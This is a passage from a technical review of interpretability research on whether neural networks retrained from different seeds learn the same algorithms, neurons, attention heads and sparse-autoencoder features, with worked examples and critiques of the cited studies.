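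Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every possible frequency, so the set of frequencies doesn't vary with the seed. Adding a second layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

An algorithm this abstract may cover both the clock and the pizza only because it ignores the difference between them. The second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), addresses this objection more directly by examining the activations. Each first-layer neuron adds a wave that depends on the first number to a wave of the same frequency that depends on the second. If the two waves have the same phase in every neuron, the activations form a disc, as in the pizza method. If the phases are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut,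 which preserves both angles separately.

When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed the original clock network from 2023, they found a disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation among the neurons of one frequency. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the supposed clock and pizza designs had nearly the same distribution of phases. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding or mixing them, formed a torus.

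This is strong evidence that Zhong and colleagues' two designs use the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and treat the disc and the torus as the same solution, since a disc is a flattened torus. I find this less convincing, because flattening discards the information that lets a torus distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

The extension to permutations is also less certain. McCracken and colleagues report that in 2024 Stander and colleagues re-examined networks trained on permutations and concluded that they don't use Chughtai and colleagues' matrix method. Stander and colleagues found that the networks instead sort elements into cosets, which are like the remainder classes in the example above. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that some version of this holds for all groups, but their experiments cover only modular addition.

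### One algorithm in circuits of different sizes

Researchers have also found the periodic method in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports it under every training rule that led a network to generalise, though the number of neurons involved varied widely.

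With ordinary training and modulus 31, the computation was concentrated in about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. The number rose to 254 when Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signals to be the same size for every neuron in the layer. Both numbers are effective counts, based on how evenly the neurons share the layer's outgoing weights, and they varied little between seeds.

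These networks show that similarity scores can be low even when two networks use the same algorithm. Runs that differed only in their starting weights had a CKA of 0.57, and their output scores had a correlation of 0.45. A researcher who didn't already know the algorithm might well conclude from these numbers that the networks work differently. Similarity is low partly because much of the output is unrelated to the algorithm. The periodic formula explains only 57% of the variance in an ordinary network's output scores, yet the formula alone gets every held-out sum right. The remainder has a correlation of only 0.235 between runs, which gives little sign of a second shared computation.

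Sager and colleagues classify all their networks as clocks, but the networks may be toruses. They receive the two numbers side by side, the arrangement that produced a torus in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' experiments. A torus network's scores, like a clock's, don't depend on the distance between the inputs, so the test would classify it as a clock. Sager and colleagues' result therefore may not contradict the 2025 finding that true clocks don't occur.

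### Recurrent networks

Unlike the single-pass networks above, a recurrent network updates an internal state step by step, so comparing two of them means comparing how their states change over time. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with 30 seeds for each of 96 designs.

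In one task, the networks had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, they had received on each of three inputs. There are eight possible combinations of these values, and the networks stored each one as a stable fixed point, a state the network stays in until new input arrives and returns to after a small disturbance. The eight points lay roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the state from one corner to another.

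The geometry of the activity differed systematically between architectures and between activation functions (the simple function each unit applies to its input), but the map of which fixed points lead to which was nearly the same across designs. Geometry was misleading in another task, where some untrained networks resembled trained ones more closely than trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other.

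This older study is better evidence about the effect of changing a network's design than about the effect of retraining it, because it groups the networks by architecture and activation function and doesn't report how much networks of the same design differ across seeds. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also had to leave out networks with an unusual number of fixed points in order to compare the maps. These were less than 10% of the total, but they are the most likely to have found a different solution. The shared map was less clear in a task that required adding up a noisy signal, where the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the activation function.

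### Many explanations of one network

Asking whether two networks use the same algorithm assumes that we can say which algorithm each one uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of a network are identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that only one explanation meets the usual standards of interpretability research. They used networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and check each one.

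The main example in "Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible subset of the network's units and connections as if it were a complete network, and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the unit's activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels.

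Several labels can fit one unit because the label depends on which activations count as "on". Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if "on" means above 0.5, and AND if it means above 1.5. Labels elsewhere in the circuit have to be consistent with this choice, which rules out many combinations but leaves hundreds.

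Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for places where changing the activations has the same effect as changing the algorithm's intermediate steps. Many algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, and another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

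They then repeated both searches on networks of different sizes, each trained on a single logic gate.

| Search | XOR example | Median, hidden layers of 2 units | Median, hidden layers of 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then label it | 45,543 | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | 159 | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the second search.

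The totals somewhat overstate the problem, since two circuits that differ by one connection count as two explanations. Logic gates with two inputs also have only four cases to explain, apart from added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding gates beyond four didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers rely on automated searches that may return only one of many valid circuits.

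*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 follow-up on Boolean tasks, investigated what affects how common equivalent circuits are. Wider hidden layers significantly increased their number. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a single circuit. Simpler tasks reduced networks to one causal pathway but increased the number of redundant circuits. This fits the earlier finding that networks have fewer alternative circuits when they have more to do.

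### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation of a network doesn't have to be the only valid one, as long as it lets us predict and control the network. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in terms of different basic quantities. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

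But those two theories predict the same result for every experiment, and rival circuits may not. The 85 XOR circuits give the same outputs when the network is unchanged, but they differ in which parts matter, so they can lead to different predictions about what happens when someone changes it. If an engineer disables the units in one circuit to remove an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour may continue if another circuit can produce it without those units. For the same reason, finding a harmless mechanism that accounts for a network's behaviour on the tested inputs doesn't rule out a second mechanism that matters on other inputs.

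Non-uniqueness also complicates comparisons between training runs. If a researcher finds circuit A in one network and circuit B in another, each network might still contain both. The researcher would have to test for A in the second network and B in the first before concluding that the runs differ. Choosing the simplest circuit each time doesn't reliably solve this, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to also account for the parts of the network outside the circuit.

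How much detail an explanation needs depends on what we want to predict. "It adds by rotation" doesn't specify which neurons perform the computation, but it correctly predicts the sums in all of Sager and colleagues' networks that generalised. It can't predict how those networks respond to damage or further training. The networks that spread the computation over nearly all their neurons were less impaired when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The more concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that addition had left almost unused.

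## Which neurons, representations and attention heads reappear when a language model is retrained?

Researchers can't reverse-engineer a language model as completely as a network trained only to add numbers, so they compare retrained language models one type of component at a time. Separate studies have examined neurons, the residual stream and attention heads, and how much reappears depends heavily on the component.

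### Few neurons have a counterpart

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons that reappear in models trained from different seeds. They compared five training runs of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and recorded the activations of every neuron in the MLP layers, where a transformer's neurons are located. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in any layer of each of the other four models whose activations correlated with it most strongly, then averaged the four correlations.

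With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match for almost any neuron will correlate with it to some degree. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, which roughly rotates the layer. The mixtures contain the same information as the neurons but don't correspond to single neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation with a real neuron minus its best correlation with a mixture, averaged across the models compared. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.75 and whose baseline averages 0.20 has an excess of 0.55. The researchers counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5.

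In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is about as small as GPT-2 small.

The 0.5 threshold is a convention. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the five small models three-quarters of the way through training and found 11.3% of neurons above 0.4, 5.7% above 0.5 and 2.4% above 0.6. It compared models in pairs, so a neuron didn't have to match well on average across all four other models, which may have raised the percentages a little. At any of these thresholds, most neurons have no close counterpart. The universal neurons tend to have a close counterpart in every run. In GPT-2 medium, their best match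 in the most similar run was only 0.105 higher, on average, than in the least similar run.

### What the recurring neurons do

Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally fire strongly, as we would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into a few families. The most common kind responds to a single word or part of a word. Others respond to the previous token (such as a comma), a position in the text, a grammatical feature such as a plural, or a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a universal neuron that fires on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it.

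Many of these neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, so a match between two runs is often between small groups of neurons rather than individual neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined which words each neuron makes more or less likely as the next token. In the second half of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a related set of words, such as years, become steadily more common with each layer. In the last layers, neurons that suppress such sets become much more common. This pattern was nearly the same in all five runs. They measured it from the output weights of all the neurons, including the great majority that aren't universal, so the pattern recurs more widely than individual neurons do.

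Universal neurons also appear early in training, and most of them persist. Nandan and colleagues found that 4.7% of neurons were already universal a quarter of the way through training, and over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. Setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer, while zeroing non-universal neurons had little effect.

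That last comparison is hard to interpret. Nandan and colleagues write that they zeroed all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the total, and it would be surprising if removing so many did so little damage. The result would be more plausible if they zeroed only a sample of them. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, so removing them should do more damage than removing typical neurons, whether or not their recurrence matters. A fairer control would be non-universal neurons with equally large weights.

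### Neurons can be interpretable without recurring

Several publications from late 2026 argue that neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that most neurons in a related model have either a single function or one that far outweighs the others. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

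These headline results describe how neurons behave within a trained model, and none compares neurons across seeds. Cammarata reports similar results in other language models. Cammarata also trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from a single model, and tests 23 open models of various sizes and families. In each of the four families of standard (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. Such tests can show that a general property of neurons holds widely, but not whether a particular neuron would reappear after retraining.

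Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't show this either, because the fine-tuned model starts with the base model's neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which is useful for auditing a fine-tuned model.

Neurons could be mostly interpretable and still rarely recur. Cammarata describes how a small image classifier may have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has neurons for particular kinds of car. Suppose one network has a neuron that fires on all cars, which make up 10% of images, and another has ten neurons that each fire on one kind of car, or 1% of images. All eleven are easy to understand, but the general neuron's correlation with each specific one is only 0.30. Two runs of the same size might also divide up a subject differently,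 and a best-match search would then find no counterpart for neurons that are easy to interpret. Checking how often this happens in the existing GPT-2 and Pythia runs would take little compute.

### Residual streams match better after a rotation

Gurnee and colleagues summarise several earlier studies, mostly of image models, that disagreed about whether retrained networks learn the same representations. Some found very low similarity between runs. Others found that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but with different basis vectors. Researchers have also joined parts of different networks with a linear map and lost little performance. If networks learn similar information in different coordinates, we would expect some of this disagreement, because only some of the methods allow for a change of coordinates.

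McCann claims more specifically that two transformers trained from different seeds share features up to a rotation of the residual stream. The first test used a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, which takes a string of brackets and outputs each bracket's type, its nesting depth and whether the string is valid so far. The second used nine runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters.

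McCann trained an SAE on the activations of one run and applied it to another run that had received the same text. To correct for rotation, McCann found the single rotation that brought the second run's activations closest to the first's, then applied the SAE again. The main score is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for reconstruction no better than always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

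| SAE from one run applied to another | Two-layer model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, no rotation | Negative at every internal point | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance, after rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation in when features fire, no rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Average correlation in when features fire, after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

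The ranges cover different points in the network. In the two-layer results shown here, the runs shared frozen input and output weights. When McCann trained five more models that shared no weights, rotation restored the explained variance almost as well, to between 0.965 and 0.987.

The rotations also look random. If R is a rotation matrix in d dimensions and I is the identity matrix, which rotates nothing, then

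‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so the distance is close to √(2d), which is 32 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m. McCann measured 31.99 on average. Any rotation whose diagonal entries sum to nearly zero would give the same figure, so McCann also compared the eigenvalues of the rotations with those of random ones and found no detectable difference. This fits the idea that the random starting weights set the orientation of the residual stream and that training has no reason to prefer one orientation over another.

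### What the rotation doesn't explain

The high explained variance after rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. McCann also tested the SAE for the two-layer model on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance. It explained only slightly more for real activations from a second run after rotation. Most of the improvement could therefore come from lining up the directions in which activations vary most, even if the two runs had different features.

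Comparing when features fire is a more demanding test, and rotation helps but still leaves a large gap between runs. In Pythia-70m, between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation, depending on the layer. McCann says that rotation accounts for most of the difference between runs. That seems too strong for this measure, since even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in a feature's firing. Both networks' activations went through the same SAE, so the gap can't come from differences between SAEs, which can arise even when they are trained on the same network. Some of the gap may come from small alignment errors that push weakly active features above or below their firing thresholds.

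One of McCann's results remains unexplained. An SAE stores a direction for each feature, which it uses to write that feature back into the activations. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia run, the best-matching directions in different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, without any rotation to align the runs. But if two runs' activation spaces differ by a random rotation, the same feature should point in nearly unrelated directions. With 512 dimensions and about 4,000 features to choose from, even the best match should usually have a cosine below 0.2. McCann concludes that matching these directions is a misleading test of universality, because the SAE reads from a rotated space. However, the SAE also writes into that space, so this doesn't explain why the directions agree. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights, with many of their features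 hardly moving in training, which is worth checking.

Similar activations also don't guarantee similar mechanisms. In the two-layer model, McCann aligned the runs' weights as closely as possible, then removed each of ten components from one run and used the resulting damage to predict the damage in the others. The correlation between predicted and actual damage was only 0.52 to 0.69, although the runs gave almost the same outputs. Ten components are too few for a precise estimate, and the alignment was imperfect, but the runs seem to rely on their components to different degrees.

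This matters for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann built three of them on one Pythia run and applied them unchanged to the other runs, where they disturbed the output between 1.8 and 10 times as much as in the original. If the hypothesis is right, rotating each vector first should help, but these experiments used only unrotated vectors. McCann also hasn't tested the hypothesis on any model larger than Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards.

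### Attention heads in 1,210 models

Bali and colleagues trained many more models to study attention heads. They count 26 architectures, treating the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights during training) as part of the architecture.

| Layers | Heads per layer | MLP layers | Optimizer | Architectures | Runs of each | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 8 | 8 or 16 | With or without | Adam or AdamW | 24 | 50 | 2 billion tokens |
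| 12 (GPT-2 small) | 12 | With | Adam or AdamW | 2 | 5 | 9 billion tokens |

They used best-match scoring. The stability of head i in one chosen run is

S(i) = average over other runs [ highest over heads j in the same layer ( average over prompts of cos(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) ) ]

where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the two heads' attention matrices for one of 100 prompts.

For example, suppose a head has average similarities of 0.6 and 0.9 with the two heads of one run, and 0.7 and 0.5 with the two heads of another. Its best matches are 0.9 and 0.7, so its stability is 0.8.

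In the eight-layer model with eight heads per layer and MLP layers, trained with Adam, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches across layers, the best match for most heads was still in the same layer, but heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

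The results for the smaller models are more precise because each score averages 49 comparisons, while scores for the 12-layer models average four. In the main results, all the scores for an architecture start from the heads of a single run, so they don't show how much the curve would change with a different starting run.

### How to read a stability score

A head can have a high stability score without having a one-to-one counterpart in another run. Bali and colleagues compared heads within the same model and found that those in the early and late layers resemble one another much more than those in the middle. If all eight heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, each will closely match a head in another run, whichever heads are paired. A score of 0.70 may reflect a real counterpart in a layer where the heads are all different. The dip in the middle layers could therefore be partly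 due to their more varied heads. The stability score doesn't correct for this, whereas Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline from their neuron correlations.

Scores also depend on prompt length. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to greater variability in how tokens interact in longer prompts, but the way the score is calculated probably contributes too. A head in these models can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so it has few tokens to choose from near the start of a text. Suppose one head always attends to the current token, and another attends equally to the current and all earlier tokens. The cosine similarity between their attention matrices is 0.68 for a 5-token prompt but 0.30 for a 50-token prompt, even though neither head's behavior has changed. The 0.70 figure therefore describes these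 models on fairly short prompts, and we can't read it as the fraction of heads that recur.

Idle heads may raise the scores too. Gurnee and colleagues observed that GPT-2 heads often put all their attention on the first token, which can effectively switch them off. Two heads that are idle on most prompts would match closely even if they had different functions when active.

### Weight decay makes heads more stable

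Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights, which help determine which positions a head attends to, tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in 25 of the 26 architectures, but eight of the 26 have only two layers, and a correlation between two points can only be 1 or −1. In the other 18, it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

This led them to test weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. They trained each architecture with Adam, and again with AdamW, a version of Adam that includes weight decay. AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP layers. It made little difference in 2- and 4-layer models with MLP layers. In most cases, AdamW barely changed how well the models predicted text.

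The comparison is good evidence that the optimizer affects the stability score, because the researchers changed only the optimizer. It is less clear why AdamW raises the score. Its weight decay might make runs learn more similar heads, or it might just make every head's attention more diffuse, so that unrelated heads overlap more. The second explanation is plausible because large query weights can concentrate a head's attention on a few tokens, and two concentrated patterns overlap very little unless they fall on the same tokens. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether AdamW also makes heads within one model more alike.

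The same architecture trained on the same data can differ in measured stability when the optimizer changes. A stability figure from one set of runs therefore applies to that training recipe and may not hold for another laboratory's version of the same design.

### Do the unstable heads matter?

Bali and colleagues tested whether the heads that vary between runs are useful to the model. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Within each layer, they then correlated each head's stability with the damage from removing it. The correlation tended to be more negative in later layers, meaning that the less stable heads there were the more important ones.

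This is one of their weaker results. They describe the correlations within layers as small and somewhat noisy, and many of the models have only eight heads per layer, so a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.7 to be statistically significant on its own. The trend is also the opposite of what is seen in the fly's brain, where strong connections are the most likely to recur, and in GPT-2, where the universal neurons have unusually large weights. If the trend holds up in larger models, it would be a problem for researchers who look for important heads in one model and expect to find them in another.

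Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it, and suggest that this helps explain why runs with different heads produce similar outputs. That explanation is plausible, but they used different metrics for the two. They scored the heads by the cosine similarity of their attention matrices and the residual stream by CKA, which mostly reflects high-variance directions, so a head stability of 0.70 and a CKA of 0.95 are not directly comparable. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would allow a fairer comparison. McCann's results provide some independent evidence that residual streams are similar across runs, although they too depend heavily on high-variance directions.

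### Previous-token heads form on schedule, but in different layers

Another approach is to choose a function in advance and look for heads that perform it. Trott did this for heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads depend on. Trott studied nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the extra seeds come from the PolyPythias project). At 16 points in training, Trott gave the models short stories and measured the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

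Strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. The development curves of same-size runs had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for runs of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, so the similar timing is more informative than the correlations. In larger models, previous-token heads emerged slightly earlier, developed faster and ended up with stronger previous-token attention.

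The heads' locations were less predictable. In Pythia-14M, for instance, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A search restricted to the same layer would miss a head that formed in a different one. Such misses probably aren't the main reason for the low scores Bali and colleagues found in middle layers, because allowing matches from any layer raised those scores only slightly.

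Of Trott's kinds of correspondence, previous-token heads match closely across runs in when they develop, but only loosely in position. It is still unknown whether they match in function, because Trott measured where the heads attend and not what the model does with the information. The curves also follow the strongest head at each point in training, so they don't show whether two runs have the same number of previous-token heads or whether the same head stays strongest throughout.

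Simple, useful heads like these may be especially likely to recur. Attending to the previous token helps with almost any text, so training strongly favours it. Heads with more specialised functions might be less consistent. Trott cites several studies suggesting that specialised circuits begin to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens, including Rivière and Trott (2025), which examined heads involved in distinguishing word senses. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits, including one for subject–verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models of different sizes and found that they developed along fairly similar paths. This is evidence of consistency across scale, but it doesn't show how much a circuit would vary if someone retrained one of those models with a new seed.

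### What is conserved at each level

None of these studies traced a complete computation through two training runs of a full language model, so the algorithm level is mostly untested. The evidence is better at the other levels, where a function or broad pattern is more likely to reappear than the particular component researchers first found.

| Level | What tends to reappear | What varies or remains unknown |
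|---|---|---|
| Individual neuron | A small minority in GPT-2, mostly detectors for specific words, positions, grammatical features or topics | Most neurons have no close counterpart |
| Individual attention head | Similar attention patterns, especially in early and late layers | Middle-layer heads match less well, and high scores may not mean one-to-one matches |
| Type or role | Previous-token heads, and a shift from promoting words to suppressing them near the end of GPT-2 medium | The exact layer, and how many components share the job |
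| Representation space | The main directions of the residual stream, after a rotation | Many individual features fire differently even after the rotation |
| Algorithm | Little direct evidence in language models | In the two-layer bracket model, the importance of each component differed between runs |

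## How much of the disagreement comes from the interpretability method?

If a researcher finds a feature or circuit in one language model but not in a retrained copy, the two models may differ, or the analysis may produce different results each time. Repeating the analysis on one fixed model shows how much disagreement the method causes by itself. Several groups have done this for sparse autoencoders and for programs that search for circuits, and the results of both can vary a great deal.

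### Two SAEs trained on the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

Each feature in an SAE has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstructed activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose feature A in one SAE has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with features X and Y in the other, and feature B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two features. Pairing A with its closest match, X, leaves B with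 Y, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm instead pairs A with Y and B with X, for an average of 0.8.

They ran the algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. With this many features, the best match arising by chance would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

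By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The similarities formed two distinct clusters, one high and one low, so most of the other features did not come close to matching. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to short fragments inside longer words.

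Training more SAEs recovers the missing features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more features per token, and higher for SAEs trained longer.

Reusing a seed can have the opposite effect and make SAEs look too similar. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why other researchers could match features between neighbouring layers so well. It might also explain why McCann's SAEs matched so closely without any rotation.

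### Why other studies report higher agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat consistency between SAE runs as a design goal and report it routinely. Their score of 0.80 for SAEs on Pythia-160M need not contradict the 42%, because it is the average cosine between paired decoder vectors, not the share of features that match. If 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other 30% had 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though nearly a third of the features had no close counterpart.

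However, their SAEs seem to have agreed more closely, since 83% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.58. They used dictionaries half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, trained them on the residual stream, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They compared only decoder vectors, so two features could match even if they activated on different inputs.

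They also compared types of SAE. A standard ReLU SAE has a training penalty that discourages using many features at once. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active features for each token, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
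| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The standard SAE was the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations worst. Paulo and Belrose also found standard SAEs more reproducible than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. This may be because Song and colleagues' average gives every feature equal weight, and their standard SAEs had many rarely active features that matched poorly. Nobody has tested this explanation by applying both measures to the same SAEs.

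### What happens to the features that don't match

One possible cause is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Two SAEs with spare capacity could split the same concept differently. Song and colleagues showed a related ambiguity using artificial data generated from 80 known features. SAEs with 160 features recovered the true features well (an average cosine similarity of 0.95) but agreed less with one another (0.77), because several learned features could closely match the same true one.

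Too little capacity was worse, with agreement between runs falling to 0.60 when 800 true features had to fit into 80 places. Common features tend to fill these places. This is consistent with what Song and colleagues found in Pythia-160M, where the average similarity between runs rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different ways of describing the same region of activation space. SAE features can only be added in positive amounts, and three directions 120° apart are enough to reach any point in a plane this way. One SAE might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might learn 60°, 180° and 300°. Both sets cover the whole plane, but each feature in one is 60° from the nearest feature in the other. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, none would count as a match.

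Gerasimov and colleagues ran simulations in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs reliably recovered the other 80, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also described another run's unstable features well. This suggests that the runs' unstable features share a subspace, but those features spread over roughly 60% as many effective dimensions as the residual stream has, and two subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature comes from a shared subspace.

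The unstable features also matter less on average. Removing a set of stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to punctuation or word fragments. However, rare features are the least likely to reappear, and a researcher may be looking for one of them.

Training SAEs on more data makes their features more consistent, but only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so good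 reconstruction doesn't mean the features have settled. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the share of unstable features levelled off near 8%, even with 10 billion tokens of training.

Pooling features from several runs is more promising. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and used them as the starting point for a new SAE. After a little more training, the new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations about as well.

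Repeating the SAE training also helps detect features that have high-scoring explanations but don't reflect anything the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations of the features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared in other runs.

### How a program searches for a circuit

Most automatic circuit searches compare two prompts that call for different answers. To study subject–verb agreement, a researcher might use "The book on the table" as the clean prompt and "The books on the table" as the corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. If this makes a singular verb less likely relative to a plural one, that edge contributes to the behaviour.

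Testing every edge separately is slow, so researchers often use an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the difference in an edge's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that activation changes. But a gradient measured at a single point can mislead if the output doesn't change at a constant rate. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over K points on a straight path from the corrupted input to the clean one:

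score = (a_clean − a_corrupted) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

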